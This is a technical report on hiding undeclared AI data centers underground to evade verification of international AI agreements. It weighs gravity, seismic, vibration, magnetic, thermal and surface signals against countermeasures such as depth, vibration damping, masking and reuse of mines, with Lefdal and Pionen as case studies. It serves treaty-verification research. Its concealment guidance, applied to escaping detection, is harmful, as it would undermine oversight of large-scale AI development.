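# Hiding data centers underground: depth, vibration isolation, masking and existing mines as defenses against geophysical detection

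## Hidden underground data centers and the signals that could reveal them

An underground data center is a computing site in a mine, tunnel, bunker or purpose-built cavern. Several operate openly as businesses, including Lefdal in a former Norwegian mine and Pionen in a Cold War shelter beneath Stockholm. A state that had signed an agreement limiting AI development could use the same kind of space to break it. An undeclared data center is one that a party to such an agreement was required to report but did not. The concealer is the party hiding the site, and the inspector is the party, state or international body trying to find or confirm it.

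### Why an agreement must account for hidden sites

Most proposed international agreements on AI focus on hardware, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips running for months. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) says inspectors must verify both that declared computing is what its owner claims and that no large undeclared computing exists. The second task includes showing that there are no hidden data centers, since a state could otherwise open its declared sites to every test and do the forbidden work elsewhere.

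Baker and colleagues class inspections and satellite images as supplementary tools, and expect them to struggle against a well-hidden site with strong operational security. They put more trust in human sources, because building underground or disguising a site as another kind of facility would probably cost more and take more accomplices than building normally, and every accomplice is a possible whistleblower or intelligence source.

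*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals, and only one of them, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), includes geophysical detection. Their entry comes with the caution that methods that reveal underground construction may not, on their own, distinguish a data center from other underground works. A tunnel boring machine, for example, shakes the ground in much the same way whether it is digging a metro line or a server hall. Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips from the factory onward because they think a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips, with each cluster drawing about 6 MW, and link them for one training run.

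Koopmanschap and Barten are even more doubtful. They think geophysical sensing can help confirm a suspected site but is useless for searching, and that damping the machines' vibration could defeat it. They discuss the method only qualitatively, so they don't say how much damping would be needed to hide a data center.

### How large the hidden site would be

AI computing capacity is usually measured against the H100, an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. According to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026), 100,000 H100s draw about 70 MW at the chips and roughly 150 MW with servers and network equipment included. Huawei's Horinger complex in Inner Mongolia has a similar power draw, at 170 MW for about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to *AI data centers updates* by the research group Epoch AI.

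The single-site record in September 2024 was a cluster of 100,000 H100s. By Epoch AI's count, the record has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. In November 2026, the largest site Epoch AI tracked was Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle, with about 1,037 MW of IT power (the capacity serving the computing hardware), followed by Colossus 2 with about 946 MW. These numbers come from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), which gives its estimates an 80 percent chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the true values. A hidden 150 MW site would be about a seventh the size of New Carlisle.

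A patient concealer could manage with a smaller data center. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that about 20,000 H100s, drawing 32 MW, could complete a training run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations in two years. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would forbid training runs larger than that. The hardware would need at least 4,000 square meters of floor space and its cooling another 1,000, which together equal the floor area of a tunnel 10 m wide and 500 m long.

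### Underground, underwater or in an ordinary building

A data center could also be hidden on the seabed. Teague and colleagues examined this option for a 100,000-chip training run and found that power and cooling were manageable but repairs were a problem. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the cluster had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and fixing such faults often requires reseating a connector or cleaning an optical fiber by hand. Construction would also require ships from the world's fleet of about 60 cable-laying vessels, which satellites can track.

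They conclude that underground sites are a more likely route because technicians can reach the racks, generators can supply power without the grid, and excavation can pass for mining or civil works. They consider it even easier to disguise a data center as an ordinary industrial building, since equipment arrives in normal shipments and neither the staff nor the construction attracts much notice.

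This ranking appears in one paragraph at the end of a paper about the sea and is not based on a model of the land options. Teague and colleagues also acknowledge that sites on land may be easier to detect once they exist. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably identify ordinary data centers above about 10 MW, mainly by their cooling plant. A cluster of a few megawatts can be disguised as a warehouse or a cold store. At 150 MW, it is harder to explain why a building needs so much cooling, and the advantage of a disguised building over a mine is less obvious.

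### What an underground site gives off

Six kinds of physical evidence could reveal a hidden site. Much of the public analysis of them comes from *Characterization of Underground Facilities* (Happer, Cornwall and colleagues, 1999), a study by JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government.

The simplest signal is missing mass. Air is far less dense than rock, so gravity is very slightly weaker above a void, which here means an underground space seen as missing mass or as a break in the rock. This effect is present whether or not anything inside the void is switched on. A gravimeter measures the strength of gravity. A gradiometer measures how gravity changes from point to point, which locates a void more precisely and cancels much of the error caused by the jolting of a moving aircraft.

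The void also reflects seismic waves, which an inspector can send into the ground with a small explosion or a vibrating machine. The boundary between rock and air reflects part of their energy, and the arrival times at many sensors give the void's depth and shape. Resolution depends on wavelength, which in solid rock ranges from about 500 m at 10 Hz to 20 m at 250 Hz, so a single tunnel can be far smaller than the wavelength used to search for it.

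Once the site starts operating, its pumps, fans, chillers and generators shake their foundations, and some of that vibrational power passes into the rock. The fraction that does is called the coupling. Much of the vibration consists of tones, each concentrated at one frequency. A transformer, for example, hums at twice the frequency of its supply, which is 100 Hz on a 50 Hz grid and 120 Hz on a 60 Hz grid. Three sensors can locate a source roughly, and a larger array surrounding it can locate it much more accurately.

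Electric current produces magnetic fields, so cables, motors and transformers all generate them at the grid frequency and its multiples. Soil and rock barely block fields that alternate so slowly, so the fields weaken mainly with distance. For a dipole, the simplest kind of source, doubling the distance cuts the field to an eighth.

A data center turns nearly all its electricity into heat, so heat and air have to leave the site somewhere. Warm air from a vent makes the scenery behind it shimmer. Happer and colleagues calculated that an observer on the ground 3 km away, using a lens 6 cm across, could easily see this shimmer if the plume were 30 degrees warmer than its surroundings and the background were several kilometers beyond it. The effect almost disappears from directly overhead, because the background is only meters behind the plume.

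Most surface changes come from construction. Digging produces heaps of spoil, new roads and adits (horizontal or gently sloping entrance tunnels), and the ground above may sink. Over one English tunnel, 4.25 m wide and 13.4 m down in clay, the surface had dropped 2.2 cm after 23 days and 8 cm after 504 days. Interferometric radar can measure movements of this size by comparing the phase of radar echoes from two passes over the same ground. A deep cavern in hard rock is harder to detect this way because it disturbs the surface far less than a shallow tunnel in clay.

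### Signal, noise and the size of the search

A sensor that picks up a machine also picks up ambient noise, the background it would record if the machine were silent. Traffic, wind, surf and distant industry constantly shake the ground, while lightning and power lines create magnetic noise across a wide range of frequencies. Detection depends on the ratio of signal to noise, so a weak source in a quiet valley may be easier to find than a strong one beside a railway.

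Engineers express such ratios in decibels, a logarithmic scale on which every 10 dB is a factor of ten in power. Because power is proportional to the square of amplitude, 20 dB is a factor of ten in amplitude. Happer and colleagues put ambient ground vibration between 10 and 100 Hz at −40 to −80 dB, relative to one micrometer per second squared in each hertz of bandwidth. The noisiest ground in that 40 dB range has 10,000 times the vibration power of the quietest, or 100 times the amplitude.

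A geophone, the standard vibration sensor, adds its own noise at about −50 dB. A lower-noise sensor would help an inspector very little on noisy ground, but it could help considerably on the quietest ground, where the geophone's noise is 30 dB above the ground's.

A motor running at a steady speed produces a tone at a single frequency, which helps an inspector pick it out of ambient noise spread across the spectrum. A longer recording lets the inspector analyze a narrower band around the tone, which excludes more of the noise. Recording for ten times as long improves the signal-to-noise ratio by about 10 dB, as long as the motor holds its speed.

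Even a clear detection may not identify the source. Teague and colleagues note that in coastal waters, ships' generators, wind farms and pumping stations all produce energy at the same frequencies as an underwater data center's transformers. Mines and factories pose the same problem on land. An inspector would have to combine the pattern of tones with their location and the list of declared installations nearby.

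An instrument's range determines whether it suits wide-area search, which looks for an unknown site across a whole region, or point confirmation, which tests one suspected place. If a geophone can detect a facility 1 km away, it covers about 3 square kilometers. A country of a million square kilometers would need more than 300,000 of them, and each would also pick up every quarry and pumping station within range. The same geophone could be very useful around one suspicious mountain, but in practice something else, such as a satellite image, a power record or an informant, has to identify that mountain first.

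### The 1999 scorecard

Happer and colleagues focused more on learning what goes on inside a facility than on finding one. They rated ten methods by what each could reveal, how far away it could work, and whether the owner would notice.

| Method | What it reveals | Range | Covert? | Outlook in 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagery and change detection | Adits, shape | Aircraft or satellite | Yes | Promising |
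| Power lines | Current and voltage of machinery | About 100 m | Yes | Promising |
| Spectroscopy | Effluents, nuclear material | Aircraft or satellite | Yes | Promising |
| Vibration sensing | Presence and location of machines | Geophone: up to 1 km; laser: aircraft or satellite | Yes | Promising |
| Chemical and biological sensors | Chemical and biological traces | At the site | Maybe | Promising |
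| Passive electromagnetic sensing | Location of machinery | About 1 km | Yes | Uncertain |
| Passive seismic imaging | Size, shape | About 100 m | Yes | Uncertain |
| Active seismic imaging | Size, shape | About 100 m | No | Uncertain |
| Electromagnetic induction | Size, shape | At the site | Maybe | Not promising |
| Gravity gradiometer | Size, shape | About 100 m | Maybe | Uncertain |

The panel had weapons plants and command bunkers in mind. A data center handles no nerve agents or uranium, so spectroscopy and chemical sensors lose most of their value, and three of the five promising methods remain. The table also gives lasers a generous rating. A laser vibrometer measures vibration from the light a surface scatters back, and it works well on an exhaust stack. But it was 30 dB noisier than a geophone when aimed at bare ground in the calmest air, and 50 to 60 dB noisier in turbulent daylight.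 The panel calls that use marginal in its text.

Imaging has improved the most since 1999, when the panel was still recommending that interferometric radar be developed for unmanned aircraft. Radar satellites such as Europe's Sentinel-1 now routinely supply the necessary image pairs from orbit, which strengthens a method the panel already favored.

Gravity gradiometry most deserves reassessment, because the instrument's sensitivity was a major limitation and a design with five to ten times finer resolution was already in development. Better instruments would help passive magnetic sensing less, because natural magnetic noise limited it more than the coils did. Better electronics would not solve the problems with electromagnetic induction either. It needed detectors every few meters across the whole site, worked poorly where there was groundwater, and would fail if a layer of chicken wire covered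 the surface. The short ranges in the table still fit current thinking, since Koopmanschap and Barten described geophysical sensing as a confirmation tool in 2026.

### Four countermeasures

A concealer could try to make these methods less effective in four ways. The first is to build deeper, under more overburden, which is the rock and soil between an underground space and the nearest point of the surface, whether that point is above or to the side. More overburden puts the site farther from every sensor, which weakens the gravity anomaly, the seismic echo, the vibration and the magnetic field. It also reduces settlement.

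Vibration isolation is a narrower defense. Mounting machines and pipes on springs or flexible joints reduces the vibration that reaches the rock, but it does not change the void, the magnetic field or the heat.

Masking means placing the site where other activity produces similar or stronger signals, for example beside a smelter or a working quarry. The data center vibrates just as much there, but the ambient noise is higher. Observers could also attribute its magnetic fields, warm air, heavy power lines and traffic to the neighboring industry.

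Reusing a mine or bunker avoids much of the digging and the fresh spoil, ground settlement and noise that come with it. It also makes gravity and seismic surveys much less informative, because the void they would find is already mapped. The site still produces heat, and one drawing 150 MW has to get rid of about 150 MW of heat for as long as it runs.

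## What commercial data centers in mines and bunkers show from outside

Companies have run data centers in mines and bunkers for years and publish a good deal about them. Lefdal, a large mine, releases its heat into a fjord, while Pionen, a small shelter under a city hill, releases its heat into the air. Neither operator is trying to hide, so the two sites show which outward signs remain when nobody tries to remove them.

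### Lefdal, a mine beside a fjord

Lefdal Mine Datacenter occupies a former mine on the northern shore of Nordfjord, in western Norway. The mine produced olivine, a mineral used in metalworking, until 2008. DEIF, which supplies the site's power controls, says in a case study that the former foreman and his son had the idea of turning the mine into a data center.

The mine has 75 chambers on six levels, with up to 120,000 square meters of floor space. Andersson, the company's commercial chief, gives the mine's dimensions in *The Norwegian Solution* as 500 m long, 350 m wide and 160 m deep, with a spiral road of 2,000 m. Level 3, where the first data halls went in, has a 330 m central avenue with side streets that are each 30 to 100 m long, 13 m wide and 16 m high. DCD's *Data mining* (2025), a data center trade article, counts 14 of these streets. By those dimensions, the streets alone enclose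 between 87,000 and 290,000 cubic meters.

The thickness of the rock cover is harder to establish. DCD places the site 60 m below sea level and 700 m inside the mountain, but neither number is the overburden. The 700 m is the distance into the mountain, which may be much longer than the shortest path to the surface. If the 60 m refers to the floor of a 16 m hall, the roof is about 44 m below sea level. The overburden would then be those 44 m plus the height of the hillside above sea level, minus the rock removed from the mine's upper levels. The shortest path could also run sideways, through the underwater wall of a fjord 500 m deep. A calculation that used 700 m as Lefdal's overburden could greatly underestimate its signals.

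Published figures for the site's power differ by a factor of two. DCD reported in December 2025 that customers were using 80 MW. 3i Infrastructure, an investment company that agreed in March 2026 to buy a majority stake, puts the operating capacity at 37 MW, with another 43 MW under contract and construction. 3i Group's *Simplified Notification of a Concentration* (2026), a merger filing submitted to the Norwegian competition authority in July, lists about 40 MW online and about 40 MW under construction, and describes all 80 MW as reserved. DCD's figure therefore looks like reserved capacity, and 37 to 40 MW is the better estimate of the capacity operating in the first half of 2026.

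That is already slightly more than the 32 MW that Parshall's two-year training run would need. 3i Group lists AI developers training large language models among Lefdal's customers. 3i Infrastructure says only one of the mine's six levels is in use for data center capacity, so there is plenty of room left.

### Lefdal's power supply

The electricity comes from the regional 132 kV network. According to Datacenter Forum's *Lefdal Mine Datacenter expand power capacity with 60 MW* (2023), this connection raised the available power from 20 MW to 80 MW. The operator installed the new 30 MW transformers in separate halls deep inside the mountain, which Andersson said was mainly to prevent access by people or drones. The company also had the last stretch of the grid reinforced to 200 MW, with separate entry points and drilled passages leading to the transformers.

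Most data centers of this size have an outdoor substation, so an analyst can estimate the site's capacity from the number and size of the transformers in satellite images. At Lefdal the transformers are out of sight inside the mine. They still hum at 100 Hz, and their foundations stand on solid rock, so putting them there has probably done little to reduce the vibration that enters the ground.

The supply lines remain, but their rating would lead an observer to overestimate the load, because lines built for 200 MW feed a site that runs at about 40 MW. To learn the actual load, an inspector would need to measure the current, which Happer and colleagues thought possible from about 100 m away.

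Backup power is modest. DEIF's case study, from before mid-2022, describes two 2.5 MW emergency generators and a monthly test of the emergency power system. If the operator has added no more generators, these could carry only about an eighth of the present load. Some customers do without backup. Andersson's slides rate Level 3 at 40 MW with redundant equipment, or 80 MW without it.

A concealer could make the same choice, because training runs can restart from a saved copy of the model, as Meta's Llama 3 run did through hundreds of interruptions. A site with a reliable grid connection could leave out diesel engines, along with their vibration, exhaust and fuel deliveries. A site that avoided the grid would have to run engines or turbines all the time.

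### Lefdal's cooling water

Lefdal is cooled with seawater and has no cooling towers. Pipes bring the seawater in from deep in the fjord at 8 or 9°C all year. A closed freshwater circuit inside the mine carries heat from the servers to heat exchangers, which transfer it to the seawater. DCD reports twelve heat exchangers on Level 3, each with a capacity of 7.5 MW, for a total of 90 MW.

That total fits the planned load. The operator guarantees a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.15, which means the whole site uses at most 1.15 times as much power as the computing equipment. For 80 MW of computing, this comes to 92 MW of heat.

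Andersson's earlier slides show the seawater leaving at 20°C, and the operator expected that temperature to rise. If the seawater warms by 11°C, removing the heat from today's load takes just under one cubic meter of it per second. The site has permanent intake pipes and a warm discharge, although both can be underwater.

ABB, another supplier, says Lefdal doesn't need high-capacity pumps to lift fjord water to the heat exchangers because the halls are below sea level. In a pipe that stays full, the weight of the water coming down balances the weight of the water going back up, so the pumps mainly have to overcome friction. Large pumps are among the main sources of ground vibration at a data center, so Lefdal probably produces less of it than a hillside site that draws the same power but sits above its water supply.

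The PUE also limits the vibration that equipment other than the computers can produce. At 37 MW of computing, a PUE of 1.15 leaves about 5.6 MW for everything else. Andersson's slides suggest that the PUE falls to about 1.10 without the batteries and electronics that bridge power cuts, so roughly 1.9 MW of the 5.6 MW is probably lost in that equipment. Pumps, ventilation, lighting and transformer losses account for the remaining 3.7 MW. Only a small part of that becomes vibration, and only some of the vibration reaches the rock. The 5.6 MW excludes server fans, whose consumption counts as computing power, but liquid cooling removes many of them.

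The operator would like to sell the waste heat. Andersson's earlier slides describe deliveries to a nearby seafood farm that would grow from 50 to 700 GWh a year. The higher figure equals a continuous 80 MW, nearly everything that a full Level 3 would produce. DCD is more cautious, reporting that the salmon hatchery was still awaiting approval in late 2025 and would use 20 to 25 percent of the heat. Selling heat would make a data center harder to hide, because it adds a pipeline and a customer who knows how much heat arrives.

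### What is visible at Lefdal

DCD's reporter found that the data center blended into the surrounding rock face. Andersson told the magazine that no local resident had ever complained about it. Data centers are normally big gray buildings, he said, but "we're hidden". He was making a sales pitch, but the layout supports him, since the halls, heat exchangers and transformers are all inside the mountain.

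Lefdal runs at nearly four times Koopmanschap and Barten's 10 MW threshold for reliable satellite detection, but its cooling plant, which would normally reveal the site, is underground. A satellite could still photograph the entrance, the road and the power lines, but a working mine could have all of those too.

Traffic through the entrance is harder to avoid. Capacity's *Data Centre of the Month* describes a single way in and out, through a steel gate and a tunnel nearly 2 km long. Every server, pipe and steel beam has to come through that tunnel. The company had three data halls under construction and planned to start another each time it finished one. Andersson told DCD that he expected bigger loads within three or four years, with racks arriving on skids measuring 3 by 6 by 3 m and weighing 35,000 pounds (about 16 metric tons). Narrow tunnels in an old mine would need widening before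 equipment of that size could pass through.

### Pionen, a shelter under Stockholm

Pionen is much smaller, and its conversion was much more conspicuous. It is a Cold War nuclear shelter under about 30 m of granite in Stockholm's Södermalm district. The internet provider Bahnhof opened it as a data center in September 2008. Data Center Map's *Bahnhof* lists 0.8 MW of power and 1,100 square meters of floor, of which 500 hold servers. A 150 MW site would have nearly 190 times as much power.

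The shelter was too small for Bahnhof's plans, so the company blasted out another 4,000 cubic meters of rock. That is more than 10,000 metric tons of granite, or several hundred truckloads, for less than one megawatt of computing. In an interview in *The Art of the Data Center* (Alger, 2012), the operator recalled that construction lasted almost two years and that the neighbors were unhappy about the dynamite. One blast threw a piece of stone through a parked car. The operator also worried that the church overhead would fall to pieces.

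The Pionen project took about twice as long as Bahnhof had expected, and the operator was not sure he would do it again. At Lefdal, miners had already removed the rock, and Andersson told Capacity that building there costs only 40 to 50 percent as much as building above ground. Baker and colleagues expect an underground site to cost more than a normal one, which fits Pionen better than Lefdal. The difference in cost depends largely on whether the concealer starts with a space that is already big enough.

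Pionen has no fjord, so Bahnhof considered drilling into the hill and using the rock for cooling. Its advisers said this would mean drilling under several hundred homes and would work only until the hill warmed up. Bahnhof chose outside air, supplemented by conventional cooling machinery when the weather is too warm. The shelter was designed for people, so it already had a ventilation shaft to the top of the hill. Stockholm Exergi's *H&M*, an account of heat recovery by the city's heating company, also lists Pionen among the data centers that sell heat to the company's district heating network.

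Air cooling leaves more for an observer to find, because fans have to move warm air out of the ground through an opening that stays clear. A single old shaft was enough at 0.8 MW, but a much larger site would need far bigger openings or another way to dispose of its heat.

Bahnhof installed two Maybach diesel engines, of a type built for submarines, for standby power. They would shake their foundations and produce hot exhaust when running, but they stay off during normal operation.

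### Other underground sites

Another Swedish site shows how a smaller data center can avoid overhead lines. The operator's data sheet, *Nacka Station*, describes a dedicated high-voltage cable that runs underground from the local utility straight into the mountain. It supplies 3.3 MW, split among three low-voltage networks of 1.1 MW each. Diesel generators can run the whole facility for 72 hours. At about 4 kWh of electricity per liter, that takes roughly 60,000 liters of fuel, or about two road tankers. Running a 150 MW facility for the same 72 hours would take about 2.7 million liters.

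Bahnhof has since expanded into larger spaces. Bahnhof's *Our Data Centres* lists Thule, deep inside a ridge in central Stockholm, and an upcoming underground site in Gothenburg with 6,000 square meters of floor and a nine-meter ceiling. The Gothenburg bunker is larger than the 5,000 square meters that Parshall's cluster and its cooling would occupy. Enough floor space is therefore fairly easy to find underground, even in a city, but supplying 32 MW to such a bunker and removing the heat would be difficult.

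Gaus names Iron Mountain among a few companies in the United States that have rented out underground data center space for some time. Gaus contrasts these sites with Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, a military complex under 2,000 feet (about 610 m) of granite. Pionen has 30 m of rock cover, about a twentieth as much, which was enough for customers who wanted protection and a convenient location in the city.

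Lefdal and Pionen remain the most useful pair for comparison because they differ in almost every feature that an inspector would look for.

| Feature | Lefdal | Pionen |
|---|---|---|
| Original use | Olivine mine | Nuclear shelter |
| Rock cover | Probably more than 40 m; exact thickness unclear | About 30 m of granite |
| Power | 37 MW operating, 43 MW under construction (March 2026) | 0.8 MW |
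| Heat sink | Fjord water, in at 8–9°C and out at about 20°C | Outside air and district heating |
| Air openings | Access tunnel; others unclear | Shaft to the hilltop |
| Entrances | One, for vehicles | Street-level entrance |
| Backup engines | Two 2.5 MW generators before mid-2022 | Two submarine diesels |
| Visible surface works | Portal, road, 132 kV lines | Entrance, top of the air shaft |

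### Measured and inferred signals

Nearly all the numbers in the table come from operators, owners and suppliers, who publish what customers and investors want to know. The figures for power and water temperature are not independent, but they are fairly trustworthy because an operator has to measure both to run the site.

Bahnhof placed measuring equipment on buildings near Pionen to check whether the blasting was causing damage. It found no problems, so the vibration from dynamite under a residential district stayed below the level that worried the builders. An inspector cannot infer from this how strongly the finished data center vibrates, because blasting is far more violent than a pump, and a sensor set up to protect a building can ignore movements thousands of times larger than those a geophone detects.

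For the operating sites, the vibration in the rock has to be calculated, as do the magnetic field above Lefdal's transformers, the gravity anomaly of its chambers and the plume of warm water in the fjord. The published dimensions give the chambers' volume to within a factor of about three, and the mine's survey plans would narrow that range. The waste heat follows from the power. The least certain input is the coupling between the machines and the rock, because it depends on how the builders mounted each machine, which neither DEIF's nor ABB's description of the equipment covers.

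Lefdal's expansion could let researchers replace some of these estimates with measurements. With the operator's permission, they could put geophones and magnetic sensors on the hillside and record signals while the load rises from about 40 MW to 80 MW. Tones that grew stronger as new halls came online would very likely come from the data center. The monthly tests of the emergency power system would provide a second check, since the operator could tell researchers exactly when each generator started.

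Construction noise, which DCD's reporter could hear throughout the mine, would complicate the experiment. The most useful recordings would come from nights and holidays when construction had stopped but the servers were still running. Detecting nothing would also be informative, provided the researchers recorded the ambient noise and knew how much power the site was drawing.

### How far the comparison goes

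Lefdal's location happens to make it inconspicuous from outside, even though its operator publishes the address, receives journalists and advertises for customers. Someone hiding a data center at a similar site could make it at least as inconspicuous and also disguise the entrance as that of a working mine.

Lefdal is unusual in combining a large dry mine, a deep fjord a few meters from the entrance and up to 1 GW of hydro and wind power in the region. A concealer far from cold deep water would need cooling more like Pionen's, at nearly 200 times the scale. Lefdal is therefore close to a best case for the concealer, and its lack of visible cooling equipment is a poor guide to other mines.

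Differences in scale also limit the comparison. New Carlisle, the largest AI data center in Epoch AI's list, has about 28 times Lefdal's operating capacity. A hidden 150 MW site would have about four times Lefdal's capacity, which is still within the range Lefdal's owners have in mind. In *The Norwegian Solution*, a newer set of slides, Andersson (2026) proposes expanding from 80 MW to 200 MW. With 14 streets and data halls of 10 to 15 MW each, Level 3 alone could physically hold 140 MW or more, given enough power and cooling. Andersson told Capacity that power supply limits growth more than space does.

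Larger sites also involve more people. Andersson estimates in newer slides that a 100 MW AI data center takes 4,000 to 5,000 person-years to build and about 170 people to run, including suppliers and the customer's own staff. At 150 MW, the same ratios give at least 6,000 person-years of construction and about 255 permanent jobs.

The slides' estimate of 110 direct employees per 100 MW agrees well with Lefdal's actual staff, which 3i Group puts at about 47 for 40 MW, even though the slides promote data centers as a Norwegian export industry and might be expected to overstate jobs. The construction estimate is less certain for a mine, where much of the structure already exists. But even half of it would mean thousands of person-years of work, with plenty of opportunities for the human sources that Baker and colleagues discuss.

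### Protection from attack as a reason to build underground

Drone strikes on data centers in the Gulf in March 2026 renewed interest in putting such sites under rock. Lefdal's operator had already cited drones when it moved its transformers into the mountain three years earlier, and Bahnhof had used the appeal of a bomb shelter in its marketing since 2008.

Commercial interest in underground space was already growing because of lower costs when the Gulf strikes added a security argument. *Data Centre in a Mine Located in The Alps* (Madgula, October 2025) describes Intacture, a data center under construction in a working Italian mine. 3i Infrastructure announced its purchase of the Lefdal stake in the same month as the strikes, but in its statement it cited cheap power, efficient cooling and long customer contracts, and did not mention protection from attack.

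If more companies and governments put data centers underground for innocent reasons, rock cover will be weaker evidence of an intention to hide, and a state will have a plausible explanation for excavation, heavy cables and server deliveries at a mountain. It could declare a small protected data center and run a much larger one behind the same entrance. Lefdal's single portal would look much the same whether one level or all six were in use, so an inspector would have to check the declared size against the current in the power lines and the flow and temperature of the cooling water.

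## Depth: how rock cover weakens each signal

Deeper rock cover weakens some signals more than others. Moving a site from 100 m down to 600 m cuts its gravity signal by a factor of 36 and its magnetic field by a factor of about 200, but cuts the vibration from a 50 Hz pump by a factor of only about 10. Building deeper therefore protects a concealer much more against gravimeters and magnetometers than against seismometers.

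### Gravity

Directly above a void that is small compared with its depth, gravity is weaker by

Δg = GρV / d<sup>2</sup>

where G is the gravitational constant, ρ is the density of the rock, V is the volume of the void and d is the depth of its center. Tripling the depth cuts the signal to a ninth. Surveyors measure these differences in microgals (µGal), and one microgal is about a billionth of normal gravity.

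The 500 m tunnel that could hold a two-year training cluster has a volume of 50,000 cubic meters if it is 10 m high. Digging it out of rock with a density of 2.7 g per cubic centimeter removes 135,000 metric tons. If the same volume were dug as a single compact chamber, it would weaken gravity at the surface by 90 µGal from a depth of 100 m, 10 µGal from 300 m and 2.5 µGal from 600 m. At shallow depths, a concealer could reduce the signal by keeping the long tunnel shape, to about 33 µGal from 100 m, but at 600 m the shape makes almost no difference.

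Happer and colleagues put the limit of a stationary gravimeter at about 10 µGal, so the compact chamber would be at the edge of detection at 300 m. Errors can be larger in the field. *Field-Deployable Hybrid Gravimetry* (Shettell, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of 24 square kilometers of forest on an island off Singapore. The team used two spring gravimeters and recalibrated them every night against an atomic gravimeter, which measures the fall of laser-cooled atoms. The atomic instrument had an uncertainty of about 4 µGal, but because gravity changes with height, a 10 cm error in a station's elevation added as much as 25 µGal. Under the tree canopy, only 59 of 262 measurements had elevations accurate to 10 cm. The combined uncertainty along the team's best path was about 27 µGal, which would make the compact chamber undetectable below about 180 m.

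Geology is an even bigger obstacle. Gravity varied by about 5,000 µGal across the island, and the signal from a deep void is broad as well as weak. At a depth of 300 m, the compact chamber's anomaly would be about 460 m wide at half its peak, so a buried valley or a change in rock type could easily produce a similar signal.

Rock does not absorb gravity. This is the only sense in which gravity surveys are "not depth limited", as Pringle, Ruffell and colleagues describe them in *Forensic geoscience non-invasive detection and characterisation of underground clandestine complexes*. Their survey clearly showed a two-level Cold War bunker in Scotland, but took a week to cover 166 points.

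A gradiometer's signal falls faster still, as the cube of depth:

Γ = 2GρV / d<sup>3</sup>

Gravity gradients are measured in eötvös (E), where 1 E is a change of 0.1 µGal per meter. The compact chamber would produce a gradient of 18 E at 100 m, 0.7 E at 300 m and 0.08 E at 600 m. Happer and colleagues reported detection limits of 0.5 to 1 E for instruments on ships and aircraft, so the maximum detection distance is again about 300 m.

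Quantum gradiometers, which compare two clouds of falling atoms, have not yet extended that range in the field. *Quantum sensing for gravity cartography* (Stray, Lamb and colleagues, 2022) describes an instrument that reached an uncertainty of 20 E after 10 minutes outdoors and detected a 2 m utility tunnel centered about 2 m down. *Detection of subsurface structures with a vehicle-based atom gravity gradiometer* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) describes one mounted in a minivan. It reached 0.49 E after 7,000 seconds in the laboratory, but its readings of the same wooded area on two consecutive days differed by 14.6 E on average. It detected a basement room and a water reservoir, both less than a meter below the surface. With errors of 15 to 20 E, either instrument could detect the compact chamber down to about 100 m.

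Stray and colleagues expected sensitivity to improve 10- to 100-fold within five to ten years. Because range grows only with the cube root of sensitivity, even a 100-fold improvement would extend it less than fivefold, to about 450 m, and geological variation could still hide the signal. Searching from the air is much harder. *Advances in Portable Atom Interferometry-Based Gravity Sensing* gives errors of 1,700 to 3,900 µGal for an atomic gravimeter flown over Iceland in 2020. Even the smallest error is about 19 times the signal from the chamber at 100 m.

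### Seismic and electromagnetic imaging

Seismic echoes weaken quickly with depth because the wave has to travel to the void and back. For a void much smaller than its depth, the echo's amplitude is inversely proportional to the square of the depth, and absorption by the rock weakens it further.

The best-documented detections are of shallow targets. In *Detecting clandestine tunnels using near-surface seismic techniques*, Sloan, Peterie and colleagues dropped a weight beside a line of geophones at a test site in Arizona. They located a tunnel 1.2 m wide with its roof 9.1 m down, and estimated its depth at 10 m on one line and 9.4 m on another. The site was far from cities and busy roads, and they considered its conditions close to ideal.

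Active electromagnetic surveys send low-frequency waves into the ground and look for the disturbance that a void causes. Happer and colleagues reported that exploration companies could normally detect a structure at depths of up to three times its diameter. A contractor told them it could double or triple that depth. The contractor had detected a 2.5 m mine tunnel 25 m down in Alaska and a 5 m tunnel 55 to 60 m down in Texas, although a later run in Texas was less successful at determining the depth.

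The tunnels in Arizona, Alaska and Texas lay at depths of about 8 to 12 times their width. If that ratio held for a hall 10 m wide, imaging would work down to about 100 m. This is probably an overestimate, because the surveyors knew where each tunnel was. A complex of many adjoining halls would be a larger target and might be detectable at greater depths.

### Magnetic fields

Far from the equipment that produces it, a magnetic field is close to that of a dipole:

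B = μ<sub>0</sub>m / (4πr<sup>3</sup>)

Here μ<sub>0</sub> is the magnetic constant, r is the distance and m is the dipole moment, which is the current times the area of its loop. One ampere around a loop of 1,000 square meters would produce 100 picotesla (pT) at 100 m, 3.7 pT at 300 m and 0.46 pT at 600 m. The airborne sensors for mapping power lines that Happer and colleagues described in 1999 had a noise level of about 0.05 pT in a 1 Hz band, so sensor noise alone would not hide any of these fields.

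The magnetic moment of a real data center is much less certain. Happer and colleagues called the strength and pattern of such fields the central unknowns and recommended measuring them on ordinary commercial machinery. A 150 MW site supplied at 400 V would carry more than 200,000 A across all its circuits, so a stray ampere is plausible. But ordinary wiring keeps the outgoing and returning currents close together, so their fields mostly cancel.

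Rock also absorbs some of the field. The skin depth, over which absorption reduces a field to 37 percent, is approximately

δ = 500 √(ρ<sub>e</sub> / f) meters

where ρ<sub>e</sub> is the electrical resistivity of the rock in ohm-meters and f is the frequency in hertz. The granodiorite around the Alaskan tunnel had a resistivity of about 1,000 ohm-meters, which gives a skin depth of 2.2 km at 50 Hz and 2.0 km at 60 Hz. A cover of 300 m would absorb only about an eighth of the field. The shale beneath the Texas tunnel had a resistivity below 10 ohm-meters, so its skin depth was at most about 220 m. Under 600 m of that shale, absorption would weaken the field about 15-fold on top of the loss from distance.

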